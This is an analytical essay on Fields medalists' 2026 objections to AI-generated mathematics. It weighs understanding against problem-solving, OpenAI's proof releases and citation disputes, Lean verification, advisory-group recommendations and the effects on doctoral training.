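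Both cases count against the word "certain", but they do not show that the old evidence was poor, since people had at least understood the strategy in one case and every separate part in the other. Bessis writes that human proofs have to be intelligible, "if only to their authors". An AI system can now produce a proof that fails even this low standard, because no one needs to have understood any of it.

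### Do all mathematicians want understanding most?

Gowers's reason for not signing, that mathematicians range from problem-solvers to seekers of understanding, comes from an essay he wrote a quarter of a century ago, *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*. He offered two statements:

- "The point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better."
- "The point of understanding mathematics is to become better able to solve problems."

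He wrote that most mathematicians would see some truth in both, but many would agree more strongly with one than the other. Michael Atiyah, a British geometer, said he had never started with a particular goal except understanding. Erdős posed and solved an enormous number of problems but did much less to develop theories.

He was defending combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements, against colleagues who saw it as a heap of isolated puzzles. One of his examples is a result of Erdős about groups in which any two people are either acquainted or strangers. How many people can there be before the group must contain ten who all know one another, or ten who are all strangers? Erdős's argument shows that 32 people are not enough to force this:

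1. Toss a coin for each pair of people to decide whether they know one another.
2. Ten people form 45 pairs. The chance that all 45 tosses agree is 2 × (1/2)⁴⁵, or about 1 in 18 trillion.
3. There are 64,512,240 ways to choose ten people from 32. On average, then, the tosses produce only about 0.000004 groups of ten in which every pair is alike.
4. Since this average is below 1, at least one outcome of the tosses must produce no such group.

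Erdős proved that a suitable arrangement exists without finding one. Gowers explains that the result is famous because it taught mathematicians to look for examples by choosing at random, not because it is difficult or has many applications. With this method, many problems that had seemed impossible became almost trivial.

The example supports the medalists' view as well as Gowers's. Even in the field that most suits problem-solvers, a solution has lasting value because of the idea that other people take from it. They may want the idea only to solve the next problem, but they still need to understand it, so a machine solution from which they learned nothing would not help them do that.

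If AI becomes better than people at solving problems, however, mathematicians who want understanding can still pursue it, though they lose a useful sign of it and perhaps a useful exercise. Those who most want to solve problems lose their goal. The declaration has little to offer them, since it describes solving problems as a means to understanding.

Tsimerman is one of them. "When you're zoomed in, you just want to win", he told Quanta Magazine, and he regards truth and beauty as things one sees from farther away. In May 2026 he wrote on X that many people enjoy mathematics mainly for the problem-solving, and that if this disappeared, many of them "might not want to do it anymore". Gowers says his attitude is very similar.

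This is an objection to the medalists' ranking of goals, but it makes their alarm more reasonable. Tsimerman's desire to win has also led him to develop theory. In 2018, while working on a conjecture from the 1970s, he and two colleagues developed a framework that gave others a new way to find hidden algebraic structure in geometric spaces. If competitive people like him leave, the profession will lose some of the understanding they produce while solving problems.

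The medalists could reply that the purpose of people's work is separate from what motivates them to do it. A surgeon may love difficult operations, but hospitals employ surgeons to make patients healthy. Scholze took this position in June, when he told Leiden University (2026) that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding.

This reply is a strong argument for why society should pay for pure mathematics, but a weaker description of everything mathematicians do. *Math after AI* (2026) notes that some have an application in mind or feel compelled to answer a particular question. An engineer who needs to know whether a method is safe may want little more than the answer. Calling understanding "the primary goal" is therefore a defensible choice of priority, but the medalists write as though the whole profession had already agreed to it.

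### Can understanding come later?

Nguyen denies that AI threatens mathematical understanding. In Proofs and Prompts, he argues that standards of understanding and proof have always changed, from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation, numerical methods and computer-assisted proofs. He says AI will be the next step. It may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what a machine produces, but he thinks this could be useful because mathematicians would have to decide what is worth understanding.

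History supports him on the first point. Few mathematicians today would give up algebra because ancient Greek geometers did without it. But past changes do not show that every change is an improvement, and people using the earlier methods still had to work out what to do with them. The proposal to interpret proofs afterwards also depends on enough people being willing to do it. In a post on Planet Musings, the theoretical physicist Matt Strassler wrote that there are already too few experts for OpenAI's October papers. But Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin was giving talks on one of the most important of those proofs within weeks.

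AI might do much of the explaining itself. The anonymous tenure-track mathematician has been asking GPT to explain proofs step by step for more than a year, and considers it very good at this. If so, AI could produce solutions that people don't yet understand and also make it easier for them to understand those solutions. The medalists allow for this possibility too.

Nguyen's best argument is that mathematicians have always used theorems they have not fully understood. If they can trust a machine's proof, they can build on its conclusion too, and the four-colour theorem shows that this can work. But a conclusion is useful in this way only if somebody knows where to apply it. Many of the best ideas in mathematics have also come from the methods inside a proof, such as Erdős's use of random choices, and people cannot reuse a method they have not understood.

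He also compares mathematical problems to finding longitude at sea, once a great scientific challenge. Satellite navigation now gives anyone their position without any expertise, and nobody misses the old methods. The comparison is fair for problems whose answers people need. Sailors wanted to know where they were and did not care whether they understood astronomy. But the answer to the Navier–Stokes problem has little practical use, so the comparison holds only if the answer was still the main thing people wanted, which the medalists deny.

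### Could mass-produced results destroy fertile ground?

The medalists warn that mass-produced "true/false" statements could destroy fertile ground. This is a much stronger claim than saying that a proxy has failed, which would make understanding harder to measure but would not reduce it. To support the stronger claim, the medalists need to explain how extra correct results would leave people with less understanding later.

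Unread theorems do no harm if mathematicians simply ignore them, but there is a danger that they change what people choose to work on. Thurston saw his own success have this effect at the start of his career.

Thurston's first subject was foliations, ways of filling a space with layers, like the pages of a book. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one that settled which spaces have foliations. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. Mathematicians advised one another not to enter it because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it. But he thought that many interesting and probably approachable questions remained, and that neighbouring fields would have advanced faster if more people had stayed.

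Thurston gave two reasons for the exodus. His papers were hard to learn from, because he assumed a lot of background knowledge and recorded conclusions without the thinking behind them. He had also wrongly assumed that his colleagues wanted answers, when they wanted to understand things for themselves and needed some theorems of their own to get credit for.

When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he concentrated instead on explaining his way of thinking and sent notes to about 1,200 people every couple of months. He was deliberately slow to publish proofs of everything he knew, which left other people room to earn credit. That field thrived, and several people found new proofs of his main theorem that led to further mathematics.

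This is unusually good evidence for a mechanism, since the same person used different methods in two fields and got different results. But the account is Thurston's own, and the second subject may simply have been richer. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) draws the more modest lesson that mathematicians choose problems partly according to whether they expect an audience.

The story also suggests that the medalists are wrong to emphasise bare "true/false" statements. Thurston's theorems were full of new ideas, and he did not produce them on an industrial scale. A fairly small number of results drove mathematicians out of the field because they solved the main problems and were hard to learn from. With AI, a company can do this to many fields at once.

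Something similar may have begun in the formalisation of mathematics. A group of volunteers had spent years writing Viazovska's sphere-packing theorems in Lean. According to Bessis, a startup called Math Inc drew on their work, stopped communicating, and then announced a complete version about 200,000 lines long. Others could not easily reuse it, and anyone who tidied it up would get little credit. Patrick Massot, an expert on formalisation, predicted that AI companies would turn the area into "a giant radioactive wasteland". He advised young people to choose less shiny projects, which is much the same advice Thurston's colleagues had given about foliations.

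Advice to leave a field is only an early sign, and there is also evidence against the medalists' view: several groups built on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof within about three months. A proper test would compare fields where AI has solved the main problems with similar fields where it has not. Researchers could track how many doctoral students enter each field and whether later papers use the methods in the AI proofs or only cite the results. They could also ask specialists whether new concepts and questions are still appearing. If the medalists are right, the affected fields should lose newcomers even though many good questions remain.

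The number of papers would be a poor guide, because AI can keep that number rising after people have abandoned a field. The test will also take time. Mathematicians took a couple of years to leave foliation theory, and in December 2026 OpenAI's first very large release of results was only two months old.

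## Do AI companies publish proofs too hastily, and has that changed?

The signatories' complaint about haste fits what OpenAI published in August and September 2026. In October the company began to disclose much more about its proofs, but it still left others to do most of the explaining and some of the citing. The mathematicians who advised it wanted the proofs published as soon as possible, but in better condition.

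The signatories' complaint contains four separate charges, and each needs different evidence.

| Charge | What would support it |
|---|---|
| No proper write-up | Specialists have to rewrite the paper before they can follow it |
| New methods not isolated | The paper does not separate its new ideas from routine steps |
| Earlier work not cited | Somebody published an idea in the proof before, and the paper does not credit them |
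| Plagiarism | In addition, the idea came from that earlier work, and the people responsible knew this or recklessly failed to check |

### The August results

The best-documented evidence about credit comes from the ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August. Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

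One of the two is about how tightly balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. OpenAI's model improved the best estimate, using an argument that the company presented in its paper as its own. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published that argument in 2016. Miller said OpenAI had effectively plagiarised his research, and that the practice looked "completely systematic".

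The other is the proof that a nonsofic group exists. Its key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019, that Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology co-wrote. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI's announcement had claimed that none of the ten problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. The company later corrected this claim.

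Thom called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary". Within days he had posted a summary on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, in reply to someone who asked what the key new ideas were. The proof therefore contained ideas worth isolating, but readers of the nearly 250-page paper had to turn to an outside expert to find out what they were.

### Missing citations, plagiarism and rediscovery

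United States federal rules define plagiarism as taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without giving appropriate credit. It counts as research misconduct only if done intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. A missing citation is a fault in a paper whatever its cause. It is not a fault to rediscover a result independently, as János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky did when they both worked out non-Euclidean geometry in the 1820s. But an author who learns of an earlier discovery should cite it.

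When a person reuses an idea, colleagues can ask what she has read and whose talks she has attended. A language model makes this much harder. During training, its developers run enormous amounts of text through it and repeatedly make small adjustments to billions of numbers. They end up with the adjusted numbers and no record of which paper changed which. If the model later produces Miller's argument, there are three possible explanations:

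1. An agent looked up the paper while working on the problem. The company's logs would show this.
2. The model learned the argument in training, either from the paper or from later work that repeats it.
3. The model worked the argument out again from more basic facts.

Finding the paper in the training data would make the second explanation possible but wouldn't prove it. A convincing test would be to retrain the model without the paper or anything that repeats its argument, and see whether the model still finds the argument. That would cost far too much to do for every disputed idea. Asking the model wouldn't settle the question, because it can't reliably recall where it learned something. Google DeepMind's researchers, writing about their work on the Erdős problems, used the phrase "subconscious plagiarism" for the danger that a model repeats an idea from its training data without crediting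 it.

AGMAI, the advisory group that formed after the medalists' declaration, asks companies in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) to search the literature for ideas related to those in each proof. It asks them to cite the papers that introduced those ideas, even if the model found them independently. Under this rule, people can judge whether a citation is missing without knowing what happened inside the model.

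The sphere-packing paper clearly fails this test. The case that it was plagiarism is weaker because it depends on what OpenAI's staff did. If they published a proof in a specialised field without a serious search for earlier versions of its main argument, one could reasonably call that reckless. Miller went further and said the company was running over other people's work "in a deliberate way". To support that, he would need evidence that somebody at OpenAI knew where the argument came from.

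### What a Lean check settles

A Lean check would not have helped Miller, because Lean accepts a correct argument whether or not it credits its discoverer. It also accepts a theorem that somebody proved a century ago, and a proof so badly organised that no reader can find its main idea. A company could therefore pass every Lean check and still be guilty on all four charges.

The check does establish that a result is correct, provided that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Small conventions can change that meaning. In Lean's main library, for example, 1/0 equals 0, because the language requires division to give an answer for every pair of numbers. Someone who forgets to exclude zero when translating a statement about fractions may state a different theorem, which could be much easier to prove.

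AGMAI therefore asks companies to supply a separate file, containing the statement without the proof, for a checking tool called comparator. Experts can then examine the few lines that matter while the tool confirms that the long proof matches them. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry took a similar view at a meeting in October. They recommended formal proof as a supplement to existing practice, with specialists guiding the construction of formal libraries, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026).

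### The release of 6 October

OpenAI announced its next large set of results in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September. It said that its internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, but it did not publish the proofs at the time. The advisory group asked mathematicians how companies should release such results, received more than 600 replies and published its recommendations on 29 September.

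A week later OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts about 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) write in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems attempted. They rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, is quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) as saying that one proof would be "an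 instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" for a human.

The amount of reading was also unprecedented. By OpenAI's estimate, the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. At that rate, 372 results would take about 46 days of continuous computing, not counting the failures. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each manuscript, the 722 manuscripts would take about 28 years of work. Two weeks is a guess, but even at two days each, checking would take much longer than computing. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reported that more than three dozen mathematicians had described the release to The Verge in words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal", and noted that the work of checking was falling to everyone else.

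#### Errors

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The file name of one withdrawn manuscript includes the date 18 September. If the model wrote it then, the error went unnoticed at OpenAI for 18 days before the release and was found less than a day afterward.

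A complete Lean proof could not have contained this mistake. OpenAI had formalised 300 results by the release, about 42% of the 719 manuscripts left after the withdrawals. In November the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, reported that about 45% of the papers had Lean code. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

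Another 14 papers needed repairs in the first few days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Three withdrawals out of 722 is also a low rate. But specialists had studied only a small part of the collection by then, so neither figure is a good estimate of how many errors it contains.

#### How closely OpenAI followed the advice

OpenAI followed some of AGMAI's recommendations, and said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the release, that it had drawn on them.

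| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
|---|---|
| A literature search, full citations and readable papers | Promised better citations, exposition and presentation in future releases |
| A repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub page and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for every result | Published both for ten results |
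| Time and computing cost | Gave estimates in hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Supplied them for about 42% of the manuscripts and promised more |
| The number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve | Gave the total number of problems attempted |
| Money to help people understand the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |
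| No more tests of advanced problems on private models | Said it was important to continue |

OpenAI reported the number of attempts, which was an improvement on August, when it had given only its successes. The day after the release, Marcus (2026) complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that nobody knew the failure rate. He was wrong about the overall rate but right that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built and trained the model. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the experiment, even if they can check every proof.

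OpenAI made the least progress on the criticisms the medalists care about most. AGMAI had said that language models could already substantially improve a first draft, so companies should make these improvements before publishing. It wanted friendly introductions and precise statements, without the invented terminology that makes many AI proofs almost unreadable. OpenAI more or less conceded that these papers fell short when it promised better citations and exposition next time.

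AGMAI said that the mathematical community would have to judge how well OpenAI had followed its advice, according to Internetua's *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), in The Next Web, quotes some of the mathematicians advising OpenAI as calling the release "the beginning, not the completion". This description is fair if OpenAI pays for the remaining work. If it doesn't, specialists will have to finish the papers in their own time or leave them as they are.

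### From papers to "raw research data"

OpenAI changed its approach again on 26 October, when it announced three more results. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" that people still had to turn into scientific understanding. OpenAI had asked outside experts to be "shepherds" who would organise groups to study the results and advise on how to release them.

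The experts recommended a different approach for each result:

- **Mathematics:** OpenAI released a proof of the local smoothing conjecture immediately and left mathematicians to organise themselves around it. Christopher Sogge posed the conjecture in 1991. It says roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time.
- **Computer science:** OpenAI released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that certain problems have no solution method much faster than brute force. A group of outside researchers would explain it.
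- **Physics:** OpenAI held back a result on the equations behind the strong nuclear force, and let outside experts decide how to publish it.

The model produced the local smoothing proof on 18 October, and OpenAI had a Lean version the next day, according to DoNews' *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026). The company published both eight days after the discovery, compared with three days for the Navier–Stokes proof, so the pace had not changed much. This time, however, it consulted specialists first, and in its statement it named the main new idea, an auxiliary differential equation that the model had constructed. Naming the idea partly answers the charge about isolating methods.

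The label "raw research data" is honest, since it lets readers know not to expect a finished paper. But it also holds OpenAI to a low standard. A chemist who posts raw measurements is normally expected to analyse them too, while OpenAI takes credit for the discovery and leaves much of the analysis to others.

The shepherds for the computer science result were well qualified. Two of the three, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, had formulated the hypothesis with Francis Zane, and the third, Ryan Williams, is a leading expert on the subject. But AGMAI had written that AI companies should not direct the effort to understand their results, and by choosing the experts, OpenAI had some influence over who led that effort and who saw the proofs early. According to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破* (2026), researchers interviewed by The Verge were excited by the results but increasingly annoyed by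 OpenAI's methods, and asked why the company was adding this extra gate.

The criticism continued into November. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) blamed the company's lack of transparency for problems that had persisted for two months. The complaint fits the unpublished physics result and the missing prompts better than the local smoothing proof, which anybody could download and check.

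### Do other companies do better?

The medalists write about AI companies in general, but most of the detailed complaints concern OpenAI, partly because it has published so much and promoted its results so heavily. Its competitors have a mixed record.

Google DeepMind was more open about its work on the Erdős problems, since it reported both its attempts and the answers that turned out to be in the literature already. A month later, though, the organisers of First Proof criticised DeepMind for not disclosing human guidance.

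Anthropic's best-known result of the summer, the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, first appeared in a tweet. This was less reckless than it sounds, because software can quickly verify the counterexample by confirming that a determinant is a nonzero constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place. A short announcement was enough to establish correctness, but not to explain how the model found the map or whose ideas it used.

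Formal proofs can also cause disputes over credit, as happened with Math Inc's Lean version of Viazovska's theorems. The code was correct, but it built on volunteers' work.

These differences suggest that the type of result matters as well as the company. A one-page counterexample needs far less preparation before release than a 165-page proof.

### The case for publishing quickly

AGMAI's first principle is that companies should release significant results responsibly and "as soon as possible". The medalists complain about haste, but waiting can also do harm. While a company withholds a proof, a doctoral student may spend months on the same problem without knowing that an answer exists.

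For 15 days after OpenAI's announcement of 21 September, mathematicians knew that the model had solved more than 100 problems but did not have the proofs. Anyone working on a well-known problem had reason to wonder whether to continue. A rough proof would have been more useful to them than a polished one months later.

Publishing early also exposes errors and lets others start building on a result. The sign error was found within a day of the October release, and specialists began explaining the Navier–Stokes proof within weeks.

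OpenAI argues that testing its private models on open problems helps it develop better tools for scientists, and says it is working to release the model behind the October results responsibly. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* offers 100,000 researchers free access to its frontier models. This would reduce the advantage that the company's staff have over other mathematicians if the researchers get models as strong as the internal ones.

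These are good reasons to post a proof quickly, but weaker reasons to advertise it quickly. A company could post a rough manuscript and its Lean file in a neutral repository, then wait for specialists to check the problem's history before telling journalists that nobody had made progress on it for a decade. AGMAI asked companies not to use mathematical results as marketing at all. OpenAI would lose little of scientific value by agreeing, though it might lose some publicity to a competitor.

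### Will mathematicians hide their ideas?

After a rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work prompted OpenAI to start its own effort, Tao predicted that researchers would become more secretive. The declaration he posted does not include this prediction. A caption in Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* (2026) described the pair as apparently "gazumped", a British term for losing a house to a higher bidder after the seller has accepted one's offer.

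Mathematicians have hidden ideas before. Scipione del Ferro found a method for solving cubic equations in the early 16th century and kept it secret until near his death in 1526, when he passed it to a student. At the time, a secret method helped its owner win public contests. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years and told almost nobody. But modern mathematicians usually gain more by sharing, since colleagues spot mistakes and suggest methods.

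An example with invented numbers shows how AI could change this. Suppose a mathematician needs 12 months to finish a proof alone, or six if she discusses it with colleagues. Each month there is some chance a rival finishes first.

| Situation | Monthly risk if she is silent | Monthly risk if she shares | Chance of finishing first if silent | Chance of finishing first if she shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
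| Rivals are slow | 2% | 3% | 78% | 83% |
| A rumour sets off a massive AI effort | 2% | 15% | 78% | 38% |
| AI companies are already working on the problem | 15% | 15% | 14% | 38% |

She should share when rivals are slow. If a rumour can set off a massive AI effort, she should keep quiet, as Tao feared. But if the companies are already working on the problem, silence only slows her down, so sharing is again the better choice.

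The Navier–Stokes episode resembles the case where a rumour attracts a competitor. The October release is closer to the case where the companies are already at work, since OpenAI ran its model on about 4,000 problems and needed no hint that somebody was close to solving one. Secrecy offers little protection on a famous problem already on a company's list, but more to someone with a promising new question or an unusual approach that no model has tried.

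There is little evidence that researchers have changed their behaviour. Buckmaster and Alpöge feared being overtaken and published early, with papers they considered unfinished, so they became hastier and less secretive. Thom also explained the ideas behind the nonsofic proof in public, though by then there was nothing left to protect. According to Harvard CMSA, the mathematicians at the October meeting recommended more large-scale collaborations that credit everyone who takes part. That would make sharing more attractive, but only if hiring committees reward the contributors.

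Changes in what mathematicians do before they publish would be better evidence. If Tao is right, they should be giving fewer talks about unfinished work, posting fewer lists of open questions and waiting longer before mentioning a new approach in public. These changes should be greatest in areas where a single good hint would let a model finish the work.

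## Will mathematicians still be trained and ideas passed on?

By December 2026, specialists had worked through several important AI proofs within weeks of publication, so ideas from AI were reaching at least some mathematicians. The threat to training is more serious, because AI can now solve many of the problems that supervisors give doctoral students, and a thesis no longer reliably shows that its author understands it.

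### How a research mathematician is trained

A doctorate in mathematics usually takes three to six years, depending on the country. The student reads the recent papers in one area, and the supervisor suggests a problem. The problem should be new, so that a solution is worth publishing, but close enough to known results that a beginner has a chance of solving it. A typical problem is whether a theorem proved for one family of objects also holds for a wider family.

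The student works out small examples, tries to adapt the old proof, finds the step that fails and looks for a way around it. Most attempts fail. Over months she learns which methods suit which difficulties, when to abandon an approach and when to settle for a special case.

If all goes well, the student learns from working on the problem, adds a result to the literature and shows other people what she can do. The result becomes a chapter of her thesis, and she presents it in seminars, where she meets people who may later write her references. Hiring committees look at her papers and references when she applies for temporary research posts and, some years later, for permanent ones.

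A problem can still develop a student's skills after a machine has solved it, but it can no longer do much for her career.

### What AI changes for a student

In May 2026 Gowers tried ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, a commercial model. It found a result in under two hours that he judged to be at the level of "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD" (quoted in Logic Matters, *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs*, 2026). A student might need most of a year for such a chapter.

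Supervisors are also losing problems they might have given to students later. According to Sina Finance's *25位菲尔兹奖得主反对AI刷数学题，到底是为啥啊？* (2026), Duminil-Copin said that AI had solved, all at once, 16 problems he had studied for years. In the passage Willison quoted, Tao wrote that people were mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion", and that such problems might become scarce.

Longer projects are at greater risk. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each month there is a 3% chance that somebody publishes an AI solution to a student's problem. A three-month project then has a 91% chance (0.97³) of being finished before that happens, but a two-year project has only a 48% chance (0.97²⁴). A careful supervisor would start to prefer short projects, or obscure ones that nobody else would give to a model. Students would then get less practice at working on one hard question for years,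 which is much of what a doctorate teaches.

Undergraduates, however, learn almost entirely from problems with known answers. András Juhász of the University of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should preserve the human ability to understand and explore mathematics, but should not keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. He is right that students can still learn from solved problems. But undergraduates know that their exercises have fairly short solutions using methods from the course, while research students have to judge whether a solution is within reach. That judgement is hard to practise on a problem whose answer is already online.

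The loss of credit may be harder to repair. Matt Baker, who sits on several editorial boards, sees a consensus emerging that journals should judge the mathematics and not how much AI contributed to it. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) agrees with this policy but asks who will then evaluate the authors. Hiring and tenure committees have relied heavily on the prestige of journals. If a journal ignores who did the work, committees can learn little about an applicant from its decision to accept a paper.

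Credit also affects which ideas people write up. Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark at the bottom of the last slide of a talk. He had already left academia and never wrote out the proof, but hoped that some young mathematician would. He later realised that by claiming the result he had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up". An AI company that posts a rough proof may likewise remove a student's incentive to write a good one.

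One remedy is to reward explanation. Sanderson proposes that universities give new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of credit they have given new proofs. Mathematicians call a step motivated if the reader can see why someone would think to try it. Andrew Ng, a doctoral student at the University of Bonn who opposes generative AI on environmental and ethical grounds, proposes a similar change in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (2026). Ng would redefine a mathematician as someone who studies human understanding of mathematics, and change how people earn credit to match. Either reform would give a student a reason to work on a problem after AI has solved it, but only if hiring committees adopted the reform before she applied for jobs.

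AI also makes it easy for a student to skip the hard part of the work. A student who is stuck can ask a model for the next step and have an answer in minutes. This saves time, but she may never learn what to do when she is stuck and the model can't help.

### Litt's plan for the doctorate

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, whom Gowers calls one of the wisest commentators on mathematics and AI, has proposed changing the doctorate. In August he spoke at OpenAI's meeting with mathematicians about a future that everyone would like to avoid. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI becomes better than people at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls anyway. Litt said this was not a prediction, but he told a reporter that there was a chance of a world in which "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

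Litt (2026) published a more hopeful essay, *A beginning for mathematics*, two days after the medalists' declaration. He says he wants the profession to produce and understand good mathematics, and to produce good mathematicians. Mathematicians have pursued both goals mainly by proving theorems.

Litt argues that theorems cannot be the real goal by imagining a monkey that repeatedly applies the rules of logic to the axioms, without considering what the statements mean. The monkey would produce endless theorems. It could also pose conjectures by listing every mathematical statement in alphabetical order, yet few people would worry that it might replace mathematicians.

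Litt then supposes that the monkey is clever enough to understand its results, explain them beautifully and concentrate on questions that people find interesting. He thinks human mathematicians would still have a job, because the monkey's answers would not by themselves give people any understanding. If people value that understanding, rapid growth in new mathematics will create more need for mathematicians than ever.

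This is close to the medalists' argument that solutions are a proxy for understanding, but Litt disagrees with them about the cause of the trouble. They blame the companies' push to solve problems and say that the outcome depends largely on the people who control AI. He writes that the basic issue is the technology itself. Existing models can produce fairly good results for a few dollars, so universities would have to change even if every AI company lost interest in mathematics.

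Litt also warns against building a new system around whatever AI does badly now, such as developing theories or explaining them. Models improve faster than universities change, so a department's new rules might be obsolete by the time it finishes writing them. He would rather decide what is worth keeping even if AI can do everything. His list includes learning seminars, chance conversations that lead to an idea, and students knocking on a professor's door.

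His plan for doctoral students follows from this. As 机器之心's *OpenAI横扫100多道世界难题，他却说：数学才刚开始* (2026) explains, a thesis used to be both a contribution to mathematics and a sign that its author had mastered the subject. A student can now hand in a well-written thesis, with new results in it, that she has never read all the way through. Litt would therefore judge the mathematics and the student separately. The purpose of a doctorate would be to become a real expert on an important question and to be able to explain it to others. Examiners would rely much more on a rigorous oral defence, in which the student would have to:

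- explain the problem clearly;
- answer repeated questions from experts;
- deal with examples she has not seen before;
- apply a method in a new situation.

She could use AI as much as she liked, and it would matter less whether she or a model had first found the result. Litt does not want to reserve problems for doctoral students. He thinks nobody could enforce such a rule and that it would be wrong to try. He disagrees here with Tao, who had suggested placing some categories of problem off limits.

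A department could adopt Litt's plan without any company's permission, which is a great advantage. But an oral defence tests whether a student understands a proof, not whether she could have found one, and she might pass by studying an AI proof very thoroughly. If AI soon surpasses people at every part of mathematics, as Litt assumes, this may not matter much. If it doesn't, the profession will need people who can do the parts that AI cannot, and may have stopped training them. Litt says mathematicians can adjust later if models remain incapable of something, but that is only true if enough people can still teach the old skills.

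The plan also works better for examining students than for hiring them. A committee with 300 applicants for one job would need 600 hours to question each for two hours, so it would probably still choose a shortlist from papers and references, the kind of evidence that AI has weakened.

### From a proof to a textbook

Matrix multiplication illustrates the path from first proof to textbook that the declaration describes. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly in graphics, engineering and AI. The usual method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices uses eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven multiplications and some extra additions.

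The reduction in work grows with the size of the table. One can cut a large table into a 2×2 arrangement of blocks and repeat the trick inside each block. Doubling the size then multiplies the work by about 7, instead of 8 with the usual method. For tables with n rows and n columns, the number of steps therefore grows roughly like n^2.81 (log₂ 7 is about 2.81), compared with about n³ for the usual method.

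Strassen's short paper gave the formulas but hardly explained where they came from. Other mathematicians proved that six multiplications are never enough, and they and Strassen connected the question with the theory of tensors, which are tables of numbers with three or more dimensions. This led to a long series of faster methods. Students now learn Strassen's trick in undergraduate algorithms courses. A result published with little explanation can therefore lead to deeper understanding and new methods if people keep working on it.

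The medalists write that without such people, AI-conceived ideas would "never become fully alive". This is partly true by definition, if an idea is alive only when people understand and teach it. AI systems might build on one another's results without human help, but the medalists would presumably not call those ideas alive. The empirical question is whether enough mathematicians will be willing and able to take the ideas up.

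Gowers suspects that most of the signatories are worried less about individual understanding than about collective understanding, which comes at least partly from human activity. AI could easily improve the first while weakening the second. A student with an AI tutor may understand a proof better than she would alone. But if she and her colleagues each learn from a model and seldom talk to one another, fewer of them will know who is working on what, or which questions the others have found fruitful.

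Collas writes that mathematics produces human understanding and "not a stock of results". A library can preserve results after everyone who understood them has died, but each new student has to develop that understanding again. Scholze made a similar point when he endorsed the Leiden Declaration in June. He said in a statement on the School of Social and Political Science website that mathematical ideas are like children, and people must nurture them over the years.

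This chain can weaken even without AI. Few young mathematicians wanted to master the hundreds of papers that prove the classification of finite simple groups. Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began writing a more orderly proof in the 1980s. Gorenstein died in 1992, before the first volume appeared, and his colleagues were still publishing new volumes three decades later. It will probably be even harder to find readers for most AI proofs, because the theorems they prove will be less famous.

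People outside mathematics also have a stake in this. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026), who works on sphere packing, argues that they cannot simply ask for the answers they need. He writes that thousands of years of history have shown that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for the extra work that hasty code creates later.

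### Who took up the AI proofs of 2026?

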